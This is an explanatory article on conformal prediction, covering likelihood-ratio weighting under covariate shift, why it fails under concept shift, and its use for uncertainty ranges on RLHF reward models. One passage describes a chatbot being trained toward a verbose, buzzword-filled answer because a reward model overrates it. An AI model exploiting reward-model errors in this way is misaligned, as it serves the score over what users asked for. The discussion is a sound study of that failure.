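# Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift and its failure under concept shift

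## What does a conformal coverage guarantee promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a single prediction into a set of possible answers that contains the true answer with a probability the user chooses in advance. For example, it could turn a weather model's forecast of 21 degrees into a range of 18 to 24 degrees. If the user chooses 90%, ranges built this way contain the actual temperature at least 90% of the time. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the framework in the 1990s. It works with any predictor, including a neural network whose inner workings are unknown, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution.

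The guarantee requires that new cases resemble the old labelled cases used to set the size of the prediction sets. If only the mix of inputs changes, weighting each old case by a likelihood ratio can restore the guarantee. This ratio is how likely the case's input is among the new cases divided by how likely it was among the old ones. If the relation between inputs and answers changes, this correction fails. The difference matters in AI because developers train systems on rewards learned from human judgements and then rely on those rewards in situations that no human has judged.

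### The procedure

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction. Write x for an input, y for its label and α for the miss rate the user will tolerate (0.1 for 90% coverage). Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a recipe that comes to this:

1. Fit a predictor f on one batch of labelled cases, then freeze it.
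2. Take a second batch of n labelled cases, the calibration data, which played no part in the fitting. For each one compute a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly the label fits the input according to f. With numerical labels the usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|.
3. Add one extra score, +∞, to the list and take the 1 − α quantile of the longer list. In practice this means sorting the scores and picking the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call the result q.
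4. For a new input x, return every label y whose score s(x, y) is no larger than q.

Suppose a courier firm wants 90% ranges for its delivery times. It checks its existing predictor against nine later deliveries. The errors, sorted, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12 and 15 minutes. Since k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, q is the ninth smallest error, 15 minutes. When the predictor gives 40 minutes for a new delivery, the firm quotes 25 to 55 minutes.

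At this level, a finite range requires at least nine calibration cases. With eight, k is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth entry in a list of eight errors and one infinity is infinity. The range then contains every possible delivery time, so it is always correct but gives no information. With nineteen cases, k is 18, so a single delivery with an unusually large error no longer sets the width of every range.

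Labels can also be categories. For an image classifier, the score can be one minus the probability the classifier assigns to a label. The prediction set is then a list of candidate classes, which is shorter for easy images and longer for hard ones.

### Why it works

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, provided the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that reordering the cases does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability does not require independence. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are also exchangeable, even though each draw affects the next.

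Write S for the score of the new case at its true label, which nobody knows yet. By step 4, the set contains the true label exactly when S ≤ q. That in turn happens exactly when S is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, old and new together. To see this for a finite q, suppose first that S is larger than q. Then at least k of the old scores lie below S, and S ranks k + 1 or worse. Suppose instead that S is no larger than q. Then fewer than k old scores lie strictly below it, and it ranks k or better. (If q is infinite the set contains everything and there is nothing to prove.)

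Only the next step of the argument uses exchangeability. Every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally probable, so the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. Its chance of being among the first k is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Ties can raise this chance but not lower it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adds that, without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(n + 1).

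In the courier example, nine errors are known and one is still to come. The quoted range misses only if that one is the largest of the ten.

The proof does not require the predictor to be accurate. A bad predictor makes large errors on the calibration data, which makes q large and the ranges wide. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The prediction set is then a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the true one at the required rate. A predictor's quality shows in the width of its sets rather than in their coverage, so valid coverage is very weak evidence that it has learned anything.

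The calibration data must be separate from the fitting data because the proof requires the calibration errors to be exchangeable with the error on a new case. A predictor usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its training errors are too small to be exchangeable with the error on a new case. Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, notes that ranges built from training errors generally cover too little and that splitting the data restores exchangeability.

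### An average over what?

A 90% guarantee sounds like a statement about the case at hand. It is an average, and it averages over two things.

One is the draw of the calibration data. A different calibration batch would change q, and with it the share of future cases that the sets cover. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases, coverage at a nominal 90% typically falls between 88% and 92%. Coverage varies much more with small batches. If deliveries are independent and errors never tie, the same formula gives the courier, with its nine cases, a 13% chance that its ranges will cover less than 80% of deliveries in the long run. More calibration data reduces this variation.

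The guarantee also averages coverage over inputs, a limitation that more data does not fix. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never contain it for group B would satisfy a 90% guarantee, because their average coverage is exactly 90%.

When inputs vary continuously, no useful method can promise 90% coverage at every single input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that if a method achieves this for every possible distribution, then for numerical labels its intervals must be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α, at every input and even on well-behaved data. A finite sample almost surely contains no case at any particular x, so it cannot rule out an unusual label distribution at exactly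 that point. A user can instead fix a few groups in advance and compute a separate q from each group's calibration cases. This guarantees coverage within each group, but each group needs enough calibration cases.

Average coverage also depends on how common each input is. If the same two groups were equally common, coverage would fall from 90% to 50%, even though nothing within either group had changed.

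### Two ways for new cases to differ

Call the distribution behind the calibration data the source distribution, P, and the one behind the new cases the target distribution, Q. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The first factor is how often each input occurs, the second is how often each label occurs for a given input, and either can change.

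*Covariate shift* is a change in only the first factor, so that Q(x, y) = Q(x) · P(y | x). If the courier firm starts serving the suburbs, long trips become more common, but a trip of a given length at a given hour takes as long as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

Coverage can fall considerably even when the second factor does not change. Tibshirani and colleagues took 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, split them at random 5,000 times, and built ordinary 90% conformal ranges each time. Average coverage was 90.2% on test cases like the calibration cases. When they resampled the test cases to make some inputs more common and others rarer, leaving each measurement as it was, coverage dropped to 82.2%.

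*Concept shift* is a change in the second factor, so Q(y | x) differs from P(y | x). For example, if the city lowers its speed limit, the same trip at the same hour takes longer. The name comes from the older practice of calling the distribution of labels given inputs "the concept". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) reserves the term for cases in which the input distribution stays the same, while *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also allows the input distribution to change. The broader definition is better suited to studying coverage, because a change in the distribution of labels given inputs can make the coverage guarantee fail whether or not the input distribution changes.

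Concept shift can also come from a change in the standard behind a label, not only from a physical cause. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs*, it can occur where people define classes relative to some frame of reference. For example, rising incomes can make a flat "affordable" even if the flat and its rent stay the same.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is while the distribution of inputs given each label stays fixed, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms remain the same.

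Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what counts as the input. If the courier's predictor had taken the speed limit as an input, the new limit would have been a change in x, and the same event would have been covariate shift. In either case, the calibration deliveries and the new one no longer come from the same distribution, so the step in the proof that made every rank equally likely no longer holds.

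### Rewards as predictions

A reward model learns from human judgements to predict how good a situation or response is. Chatbot developers use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare responses, the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues apply conformal prediction to reward modeling. The input x is a prompt together with a response, the label y is a rating, and the prediction set is a range of rewards. They hold back a fifth of the rated training examples as calibration data and set the threshold by the same quantile rule as in the courier example.

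Such a range covers the human judgement. If raters reliably overvalue confident prose, a valid range will contain the overvalued rating. When people supply comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") instead of ratings, nobody observes a reward at all. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, build conformal sets for the comparisons, which are observable, and work back to the differences in reward that could plausibly have produced them. Unlike the first step, the second assumes a formula linking rewards to choices, and their bound on the miss rate grows with the error in that formula. The bound is α(1 + Δ/γ), where γ is the miss rate set for the comparisons and Δ is the average distance between the true choice probabilities and the formula's. With α at 0.1 and both γ and Δ at 0.05, the bound is 20%, compared with 10% if the formula were exactly right.

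A range is useful to an agent acting on a learned reward because, with only single scores, the agent will pursue an error as readily as a real improvement. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with four responses to a request for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gives 8 to a response that does what the user asked and 20 to a long one full of bold type and buzzwords. The training method they study reinforces responses in proportion to how far they score above the group's average, which the outlier has raised to 9. Training therefore pushes the chatbot away from the good answer and strongly towards the bad one. A wide range around the 20 would have shown that the score was uncertain, and the agent could then have discounted it, asked a person, or ranked its options by the bottom of each range. Ranking this way requires only a lower limit, and *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses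 a one-sided conformal bound of this kind for process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as its end.

There is still little evidence that such ranges improve an agent's behaviour. Pan and colleagues compared their method with more than a dozen others on three sets of human-preference data, keeping the half of the test cases on which each method was most confident. Their method's predictions were the most accurate on all three sets, though on one they explained only slightly more of the variance than the best rival's (0.543 against 0.527). But these were mainly offline tests on held-out examples from the same datasets. They show that the ranges can be used to separate reliable scores from unreliable ones among responses similar to those people had already rated.

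An agent in training moves away from such responses. Pan and colleagues describe how a chatbot drifts, as it learns, towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and they concede that severe shift may affect the reliability of their ranges. Using a learned reward on such unfamiliar answers is reward extrapolation. The drift changes P(x) and may also change P(y | x), for instance if the features that describe a situation stop meaning what they meant when people gave their ratings. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this breakdown model splintering.

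## How does weighting restore coverage when only the inputs change?

Suppose training changes which answers a chatbot gives but not how people would rate any particular answer. This is covariate shift. The calibration data still show how large the reward model's errors are on each kind of answer. Only the proportions are wrong, with too many of the answers that have become rare and too few of those that have become common.

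Pollsters have a standard remedy for this problem. If young people make up 10% of a sample but 20% of voters, each young respondent counts double. Tibshirani and colleagues brought the idea to conformal prediction in 2019. They count each calibration score in proportion to the likelihood ratio of its input,

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

which is how many times more likely the input is under the target distribution than under the source. A threshold computed from the weighted scores gives coverage of at least 1 − α under the target distribution. Like the ordinary guarantee, this one holds for any predictor and any number of calibration cases. Weighting has since become the standard tool for covariate shift, according to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026).

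### An example with two groups

The simplest covariate shift changes only how common a few groups are. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, imagine a study of pupils in one city that over-represents the schools more willing to take part. Within each school, the researchers pick pupils at random. Every pupil in a school therefore has the same likelihood ratio, which is the school's share of the city's pupils divided by its share of the pupils in the study.

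Suppose the population has two groups, A and B, and the predictor does better on A. Its nonconformity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 3 in group B. Group A makes up 80% of the source distribution but only 20% of the target. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the calibration set is so large that chance does not affect the threshold.

The ordinary 90% threshold is the value t that 90% of source scores do not exceed. No score in group A exceeds 1, so for any t between 1 and 3 the condition is

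0.8 + 0.2 · t/3 = 0.9

and t is 1.5. This threshold covers everyone in group A and half of group B. Under the source distribution that averages to 90%. Under the target distribution it averages to 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5, or 60%.

The ordinary threshold is too low because the calibration data contain too many of the easy cases. The weights correct the mix. They are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for group A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for group B, so that the weighted calibration data are 20% A and 80% B, like the target. The condition becomes

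0.2 + 0.8 · t/3 = 0.9

and t is 2.625. This covers 87.5% of group B and, with all of group A, 90% of the target.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.5 | 2.625 |
| Coverage in group A | 100% | 100% |
| Coverage in group B | 50% | 87.5% |
| Average under the source | 90% | 97.5% |
| Average under the target | 60% | 90% |

Weighting can also narrow the sets. If the target were 95% A, the ordinary threshold would cover 97.5% of cases, more than the user asked for. The weighted threshold would be about 0.93, which would cover 93% of group A and only 31% of group B, so overall coverage would again be 90%.

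### The procedure

With a finite calibration batch, the new case has to count as well. The full recipe is as follows:

1. Fit the predictor and compute the calibration scores, exactly as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
2. Compute w for each calibration input and for the new input x. Add all n + 1 values to get a total, W.
3. Give each calibration score a share of the total equal to its weight divided by W. Place the new case's share, w(x)/W, at +∞.
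4. Go up the sorted scores, adding their shares, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold q. If the calibration scores run out first, q is infinite.
5. Return every label y whose score s(x, y) is no larger than q.

If all weights are equal, each share is 1/(n + 1) and this is the ordinary procedure.

The new case's score depends on a label that nobody knows yet, so its share of the weight is placed at infinity, the most cautious assumption. In the ordinary procedure, this always just adds one entry to the list. With weights, the effect depends on the new input.

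Suppose the two-group example has 100 calibration cases, 80 from A and 20 from B. Their weights add up to 80 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 100. A new case from A adds 0.25 to the total, so only 0.2% of the weight is placed at infinity. A new case from B adds 4, which places 3.8% there. The high scores in such a batch all come from B. The running sum of the weights passes 90% at the 18th smallest of the 20 B scores for the new A case, and at the 19th for the new B case. So the same calibration data give different thresholds for different inputs, which cannot happen in ordinary split conformal prediction.

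With only 20 calibration cases, 16 from A and 4 from B, a new case from B puts 4/24 of the weight at infinity, or 16.7%. The weights on the calibration scores then can't add up to 90%, so the prediction set contains every possible label. Pournaderi (2026) points out in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* that this happens whenever the share at infinity exceeds α. Because w averages 1 over the source distribution, the calibration weights usually add up to roughly n, so a finite 90% set takes about 9 · w(x) calibration cases. An input that is as common as before needs nine, the same as without weighting, and a case from group B needs 36.

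The user needs to know w only up to a constant factor. Multiplying every weight by the same number also multiplies W by that number, so the shares stay the same. In the example, weights of 1 and 16 would work as well as 0.25 and 4. The user only needs to know that cases from B have become 16 times more common relative to cases from A.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) uses an equivalent description of the prediction set to connect it to hypothesis testing. For each candidate label, the new case is given the score it would have if that label were true. The shares of all cases that score at least as high, including the new case, add up to a p-value for the hypothesis that the candidate is the true label. The prediction set consists of the labels whose p-value is greater than α.

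### Why these weights are the right ones

The proof assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from P and that the new case is an independent draw from Q. The target distribution Q must not depend on which calibration cases were drawn. The proof also requires overlap, since w(x) is not finite for an input that occurs under the target but never under the source.

Tibshirani and colleagues suppose that we know the inputs and labels of all n + 1 cases, but not which case is the new one. They then calculate the probability that each case is the new one.

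1. If all cases came from the same distribution, every card would be equally likely, with probability 1/(n + 1). This is the ordinary proof, in which every rank is equally probable.

2. Under a shift, suppose card i is the new case. Then card i came from Q and all the others came from P, so the probability density of the cards is

   Q(xᵢ, yᵢ) · (the product of P(xⱼ, yⱼ) over all other cards j)

3. Multiply and divide by P(xᵢ, yᵢ), so that the product takes in every card:

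   [Q(xᵢ, yᵢ) / P(xᵢ, yᵢ)] · (the product of P(xⱼ, yⱼ) over all cards j)

The product is now the same whichever card is the new case, so only the ratio in front affects which card is more likely to be the new one.

4. Split the ratio into an input factor and a label factor:

   Q(xᵢ, yᵢ) / P(xᵢ, yᵢ) = [Q(xᵢ) / P(xᵢ)] · [Q(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ)] = w(xᵢ) · 1

The label factor cancels in this line because labels given inputs have the same distribution under P and Q. No other line of the proof uses that assumption. Under concept shift, the two distributions differ, so the factor would remain.

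5. The probability that card i is the new case is therefore proportional to w(xᵢ). Since the probabilities must add up to 1, it is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of w over all the cards. These are exactly the shares in the procedure.

6. Given the cards, then, the new case's score is a random draw from the scores on the cards, with these shares as probabilities. A draw from any distribution is at or below that distribution's 1 − α quantile with probability at least 1 − α, by the definition of a quantile. This is true for every possible set of cards, so it is true on average over all of them.

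7. The quantile in step 6 includes the new case's actual score, where the procedure puts infinity. Moving one score upwards can only raise a quantile or leave it where it was. The procedure's threshold is therefore at least as high, and coverage is still at least 1 − α.

One calibration case and one new case are enough to check step 5. Suppose the two cards show one member of group A and one of group B. The formula gives the B card a probability of 4/4.25, or 94%, of being the new case. The chance that the calibration case is from A and the new case is from B is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The first possibility therefore has a probability of 0.64/0.68, or 94%, which matches the formula.

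The proof does not assume an upper bound on w. In Pournaderi's main examples, the inputs follow a normal distribution whose mean shifts, so w(x) grows without bound in one direction. The guarantee still holds, though the prediction set may well be infinite at inputs with a very large weight.

### Weighted exchangeability

Ordinary conformal prediction needs exchangeability rather than independence, and the weighted version has a matching condition. Tibshirani and colleagues call cases v₁, …, vₘ *weighted exchangeable* if their joint density can be written as

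f(v₁, …, vₘ) = w₁(v₁) · w₂(v₂) · … · wₘ(vₘ) · g(v₁, …, vₘ)

where g has the same value for every ordering of the cases. All the information about order is then in the weight functions. If every weight function equals 1, this is ordinary exchangeability. Covariate shift is the special case in which the calibration cases have weight 1 and the new case has weight w(x).

The condition allows the cases to depend on each other. Suppose a courier firm calibrates its predictor on its morning deliveries, then makes an afternoon delivery in a part of town it seldom visits. A storm slows every trip that day, so one late delivery makes it more likely that the next is late too. If the storm affects morning and afternoon trips alike, its effect belongs to g, and a weight for the unusual destination is enough to restore the guarantee.

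Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) showed in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that the card argument extends to any joint density. One can compute how likely each card is to be the new case by summing the density over every possible ordering. On their account, the theory does not strictly need conditions such as exchangeability, which make the calculation practical. Without such a condition, the user must know the whole joint density and sum over all the orderings. There are 3.6 million orderings for nine old deliveries and one new one, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for twenty old ones and one new one.

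Under covariate shift, the calculation needs only n + 1 weights, one per case, because every ordering that puts the same case last has the same density. The weights depend only on inputs, so the user doesn't need the new case's label to compute them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the coverage guarantee for any shift where the user knows the full ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y). They add that estimating this ratio is feasible mainly when it depends on the input alone or, as in label shift, on the label alone.

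### A guarantee for one target, on average

Like the ordinary guarantee, the weighted one averages over calibration batches, so a particular batch can give a threshold that is too low. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* shows that running the weighted procedure at a somewhat higher coverage level than desired produces sets that reach the desired coverage for all but a small fraction of batches. It also gives an explicit formula for how much higher the level should be.

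The guarantee also averages over inputs, but weights them by their proportions in the target distribution. In the two-group example, group B gets 87.5% coverage when it makes up most of the target and 31% when it makes up a twentieth. The weights are correct for only one target. If the target later moved from 20% A to no A and the user kept the old weights, coverage would fall from 90% to 87.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues observe that coverage at every input would protect against all covariate shifts at once. No useful method can guarantee such coverage when inputs vary continuously. Weighting is feasible because it corrects for a single shift that the user already knows.

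Coverage can also be higher than the user asked for. Without weights or tied scores, the excess is at most 1/(n + 1), because each score adds that much to the running sum. With weights, a single case can hold a large share of the total weight, so the running sum can jump from well below 90% to well above it. Tibshirani and colleagues conclude that a useful upper bound does not seem possible without further conditions on the weights.

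Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, proves that a randomised version of the weighted procedure removes the excess coverage, giving exactly 1 − α. In the earlier batch of 16 cases from A and 4 from B, the ordinary weighted procedure always returned every possible label for a new case from B. If the highest calibration score belongs to a case from B, the randomised version returns every label only 40% of the time. The other 60% of the time, it includes only labels whose scores are no higher than that calibration score. However, two identical new cases can receive different prediction sets only because of the random draw. When people must justify individual decisions, slight over-coverage may be easier to defend.

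Li also finds that the score giving the shortest sets on average under the target distribution is one divided by the density of the label given the input, so the most probable labels enter the set first. This score does not involve the likelihood ratio w, which affects only where the set stops. The best order in which to add labels is the same under the source and the target because covariate shift leaves the probability of each label for a given input unchanged.

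### Targets known by design or chosen by the user

The theorem applies exactly only if the user knows w. Sometimes the sampling design determines it. For example, researchers who deliberately sampled small schools at three times the rate of large ones know the ratio without estimating it. Bhattacharyya and Barber stress that coverage requires only the group weights. Users don't need to know how inputs or labels are distributed within a group, provided those distributions are the same in the source and the target.

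A single summary number can be enough to find the likelihood ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine two hospitals, one of which has measured an expensive outcome for its patients. The other wants predictions of that outcome for its own patients. It shares their other measurements but, for privacy, discloses only what fraction of them have a certain sensitive trait, not which patients do. If patients with the trait are alike at the two hospitals in every other respect, and so are patients without it, the likelihood ratio depends only on the trait and can be computed from the fraction of patients who have it at each hospital.

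The target can also be a hypothetical population. If a user gives every group an equal share of it, whatever the group's real size, the guarantee applies to the unweighted average of the groups' coverage rates. This prevents one very large group from dominating the result, but high rates in some groups can still offset a low rate in another.

Tibshirani and colleagues extend this by choosing a target distribution concentrated around a single input x₀. Calibration cases near x₀ receive higher weights than distant ones. A courier could use this to get ranges that are valid on average for trips of around ten kilometres. The method partly substitutes for coverage at each individual input. However, the guarantee holds only around the centre the user chose in advance, so trips of around thirty kilometres need new weights and a new threshold.

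### A test on real measurements

Tibshirani and colleagues designed the airfoil experiment to test the weighted procedure. Resampling the test cases in that experiment lowered the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction. Each measurement consists of a noise level and five inputs, including the sound's frequency and the wing section's angle to the air. In each random split, they fitted a linear regression to one quarter of the data and used another quarter for calibration. The remaining half served as test cases without any shift.

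To create a shifted test set, they drew cases from that half with replacement, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−x₁ + x₅)

where x₁ is the logarithm of the frequency and x₅ the logarithm of a thickness measured at the wing's surface. This is called exponential tilting. It makes low frequencies and large thicknesses more common, and a case whose x₁ is lower by one unit becomes about 2.7 times more likely to enter the test set. The spread of noise levels varies with these inputs, so a different mix of inputs produces a different mix of errors. The same exponential formula serves as w, because the weights need to be right only up to a constant.

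| Test cases | Calibration | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

The true weights brought average coverage back to the 90% target. Weights estimated from unlabelled inputs also restored coverage, which averaged 91.0% with each of two estimation methods. Coverage varied more from split to split than it had without a shift, because the weighted threshold depends mostly on the few calibration cases with large weights.

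The experiment is good evidence that the procedure works on real data with a crude predictor and a few hundred calibration cases. The researchers chose which measurements to repeat by looking only at the inputs, which guaranteed that the distribution of noise levels given the inputs stayed the same. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that shifts in practice are covariate shifts.

The improvement in coverage came from longer intervals. Ordinary intervals had the same length whether or not the test cases had shifted, since they depend only on the calibration data. The weighted intervals were longer, even than ordinary intervals computed from a correspondingly smaller calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues attribute this to the regression, which they had fitted to the source distribution and not adjusted for the shift. Weighting corrects the width of the intervals for the new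 inputs but does not improve the predictions at their centre. A user who wants shorter intervals under the target distribution has to adapt the predictor as well.

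## What if the weights must be estimated or the new inputs are rare in the old data?

Most users do not know the likelihood ratio and must estimate it from the calibration cases and a batch of new inputs without labels. Errors in the estimate can lower coverage. Even if the ratio is known exactly, when the old data contain few cases like the new ones, the weighted threshold depends on those few, and many prediction sets contain every possible label.

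### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

In the airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier. They pooled the source and target inputs, marked each with the sample it came from, and trained the classifier to predict the mark. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that input x came from the target sample, the estimated weight is the odds:

ŵ(x) = p(x) / (1 − p(x))

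This works because, by Bayes' rule, the true odds that a pooled input x came from the target are Q(x)/P(x) times the ratio of the two sample sizes. The sample-size ratio is the same for every input, and weights matter only up to a constant factor, so the odds can serve as weights.

In the two-group example, suppose the user has 100 source inputs (80 from A, 20 from B) and 300 target inputs (60 from A, 240 from B). The odds that an input comes from the target are 60/80 = 0.75 for A and 240/20 = 12 for B. Both are three times the true weights of 0.25 and 4, so a case from B still counts 16 times as much as a case from A.

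The classifier needs no labels from the target. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) train it on inputs that they don't use for calibration or prediction, so that they can treat the estimated weights as fixed in the proof.

The airfoil data were an easy test of this method because they had only five inputs and one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, assumes exactly the kind of shift the researchers had created. The other, a random forest, makes no such assumption. It gave the same average coverage, but some of its intervals were much longer. In about 2% of cases it also estimated the probability of "target" as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

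### What errors in the weights cost

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, proved a bound on the coverage lost to estimation. They wanted to predict how untreated patients would have responded to a treatment, using data from treated patients, who may differ in age or health. Scale the true and estimated weights so that both average 1 over the source distribution. Coverage under the target is then at least

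1 − α − ½ · E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|

where E is the average over source inputs. The loss is at most half the expected absolute error of the weights. Ai and Ren's own coverage theorem reduces to this bound when labels given inputs do not change.

The estimated weights are exactly right for some other target distribution, in which input x has probability ŵ(x) · P(x), so coverage is at least 1 − α for new cases from that distribution. The probability of any event, including a miss, differs between that distribution and the real target by at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each input. The bound subtracts this amount from 1 − α.

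Suppose the user believes that the target is 30% A and 70% B, when it is really 20% A and 80% B. The estimated weights are then 0.375 for A and 3.5 for B, instead of 0.25 and 4. Half the expected absolute error in the weights is ½ · (0.8 · 0.125 + 0.2 · 0.5) = 0.1, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%. With the scores of the earlier example, actual coverage falls only to 88.6%. The guarantee is lower because it must hold for any scores, including those for which the error in the weights reduces coverage the most.

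When only the mix of groups changes, the bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose ten groups are equally common in the source and the target, and the user estimates their source shares from 1,000 cases. The bound then subtracts nearly four percentage points. Bhattacharyya and Barber proved much tighter bounds for this situation. *Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Prediction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which the loss is at most the largest ratio, across groups, of target share to number of calibration cases. Here that is 0.1/100, or a tenth of a percentage point.

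### Inputs with many features

With ten groups, the user has to estimate ten numbers. Without groups, the weight can be any function of the input, and small differences between the distributions multiply across features. Suppose an input has 100 independent features, and the value of each is 10% more common under the target than under the source. Its weight is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. Estimating 12% instead of 10% for each feature would make the weight about six times too large.

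A classifier can also separate the two samples well and still give poor odds, because a small error in a probability near 1 changes the weight a lot. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, while 0.99 gives 99. According to *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), methods that don't limit the weights overestimate them where the target has many inputs and the source has few or none. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other is no easier, because density estimates get worse quickly as the number of features grows. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls ratio estimation ill-posed in high dimensions and says that the estimation error nullifies the coverage guarantee.

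The problem is easier if a simple variable drives the whole shift. Tibshirani and colleagues imagine predicting life expectancy, y, from a large set of genetic measurements, x, in a population whose mix of ancestries, z, has changed. If people of the same ancestry have the same distribution of genetic measurements as before, then

w(z, x) = [Q(z) · P(x | z)] / [P(z) · P(x | z)] = Q(z) / P(z)

The terms for the genetic measurements cancel, so the user only needs to estimate how common each ancestry is. They would not cancel if the laboratory had also changed its equipment, so that people of the same ancestry gave different measurements.

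### Methods that depend less on the ratio

A doubly robust method combines two estimates and needs only one of them to be accurate. Lei and Candès get this property from their choice of nonconformity score. For each input x, they estimate a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) that should contain 90% of the labels. The score for a label y is the larger of l(x) − y and y − u(x), which is negative when y is inside the limits.

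If the limits are accurate, 90% of scores are zero or less at every input. The 90% threshold is then close to zero for any mix of inputs, so wrong weights do little harm. If the limits are wrong but the weights are accurate, weighting corrects the coverage. Ai and Ren give a version in which the loss depends on the product of the two errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute on the order of 0.01. However, both estimates are likely to be poor for inputs that are rare in the source, because the user has little data there.

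Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the ratio. They fit a threshold h(x) that varies with the input. The training objective rewards a good fit to the calibration scores and also pulls a rescaled h towards the true ratio w. The pull is possible without knowing w. Leaving out the rescaling, the average squared distance between h and w over the source is

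E_P[h²] − 2 · E_P[w · h] + E_P[w²]

The last term does not depend on h, so it does not affect training. The middle term contains w, but averaging w · h over the source is the same as averaging h over the target. The user can therefore estimate both remaining terms from unlabelled inputs, using one sample from the source and one from the target.

The guarantee still depends on w. Apart from sampling error, the coverage loss is at most 1 − α times the average distance between w and the closest function the method can represent. A richer family of functions reduces this distance but makes overfitting more likely.

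Joshi and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells, where the task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. The images came from 14 laboratory experiments, which varied in lighting and cell shape. Each experiment served in turn as the target, with the other 13 as the source.

| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 5.36 points |
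| Weighted, with estimated ratio | 4.03 points |
| Doubly robust | 2.62 points |
| Joshi and colleagues | 1.56 points |

Estimated weights removed only a quarter of the error, far less than in the airfoil experiment. The researchers assumed that the relation between images and treatments was the same in all the experiments. If it was not, concept shift caused some of the remaining error, and better weights could not have removed that part.

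### Effective sample size

Even correct weights make a calibration batch less informative. A common rule of thumb for the loss is the effective sample size:

n̂ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all weights are equal, n̂ equals n. Suppose a batch in the two-group example has 50 cases, 40 from A and 10 from B. The weights add up to 40 · 0.25 + 10 · 4 = 50, and their squares add up to 40 · 0.0625 + 10 · 16 = 162.5. The effective sample size is 50²/162.5, so the 50 cases count as about 15 equally weighted ones.

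Tibshirani and colleagues checked this rule on the airfoil data by running ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted test cases with only n̂ calibration cases. Coverage varied from split to split by almost the same amount as with weighting. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) extends weighting from prediction sets to whole predictive distributions, and also describes this loss of reliability as a drawback of the method.

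A batch is therefore more likely to give coverage well below the target. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, observed this in four public datasets, including measurements of wine quality and concrete strength. They also bounded the shortfall in terms of the largest weight. When that weight is large, the number of calibration cases needed to keep the bound at a given level grows with the square of the weight.

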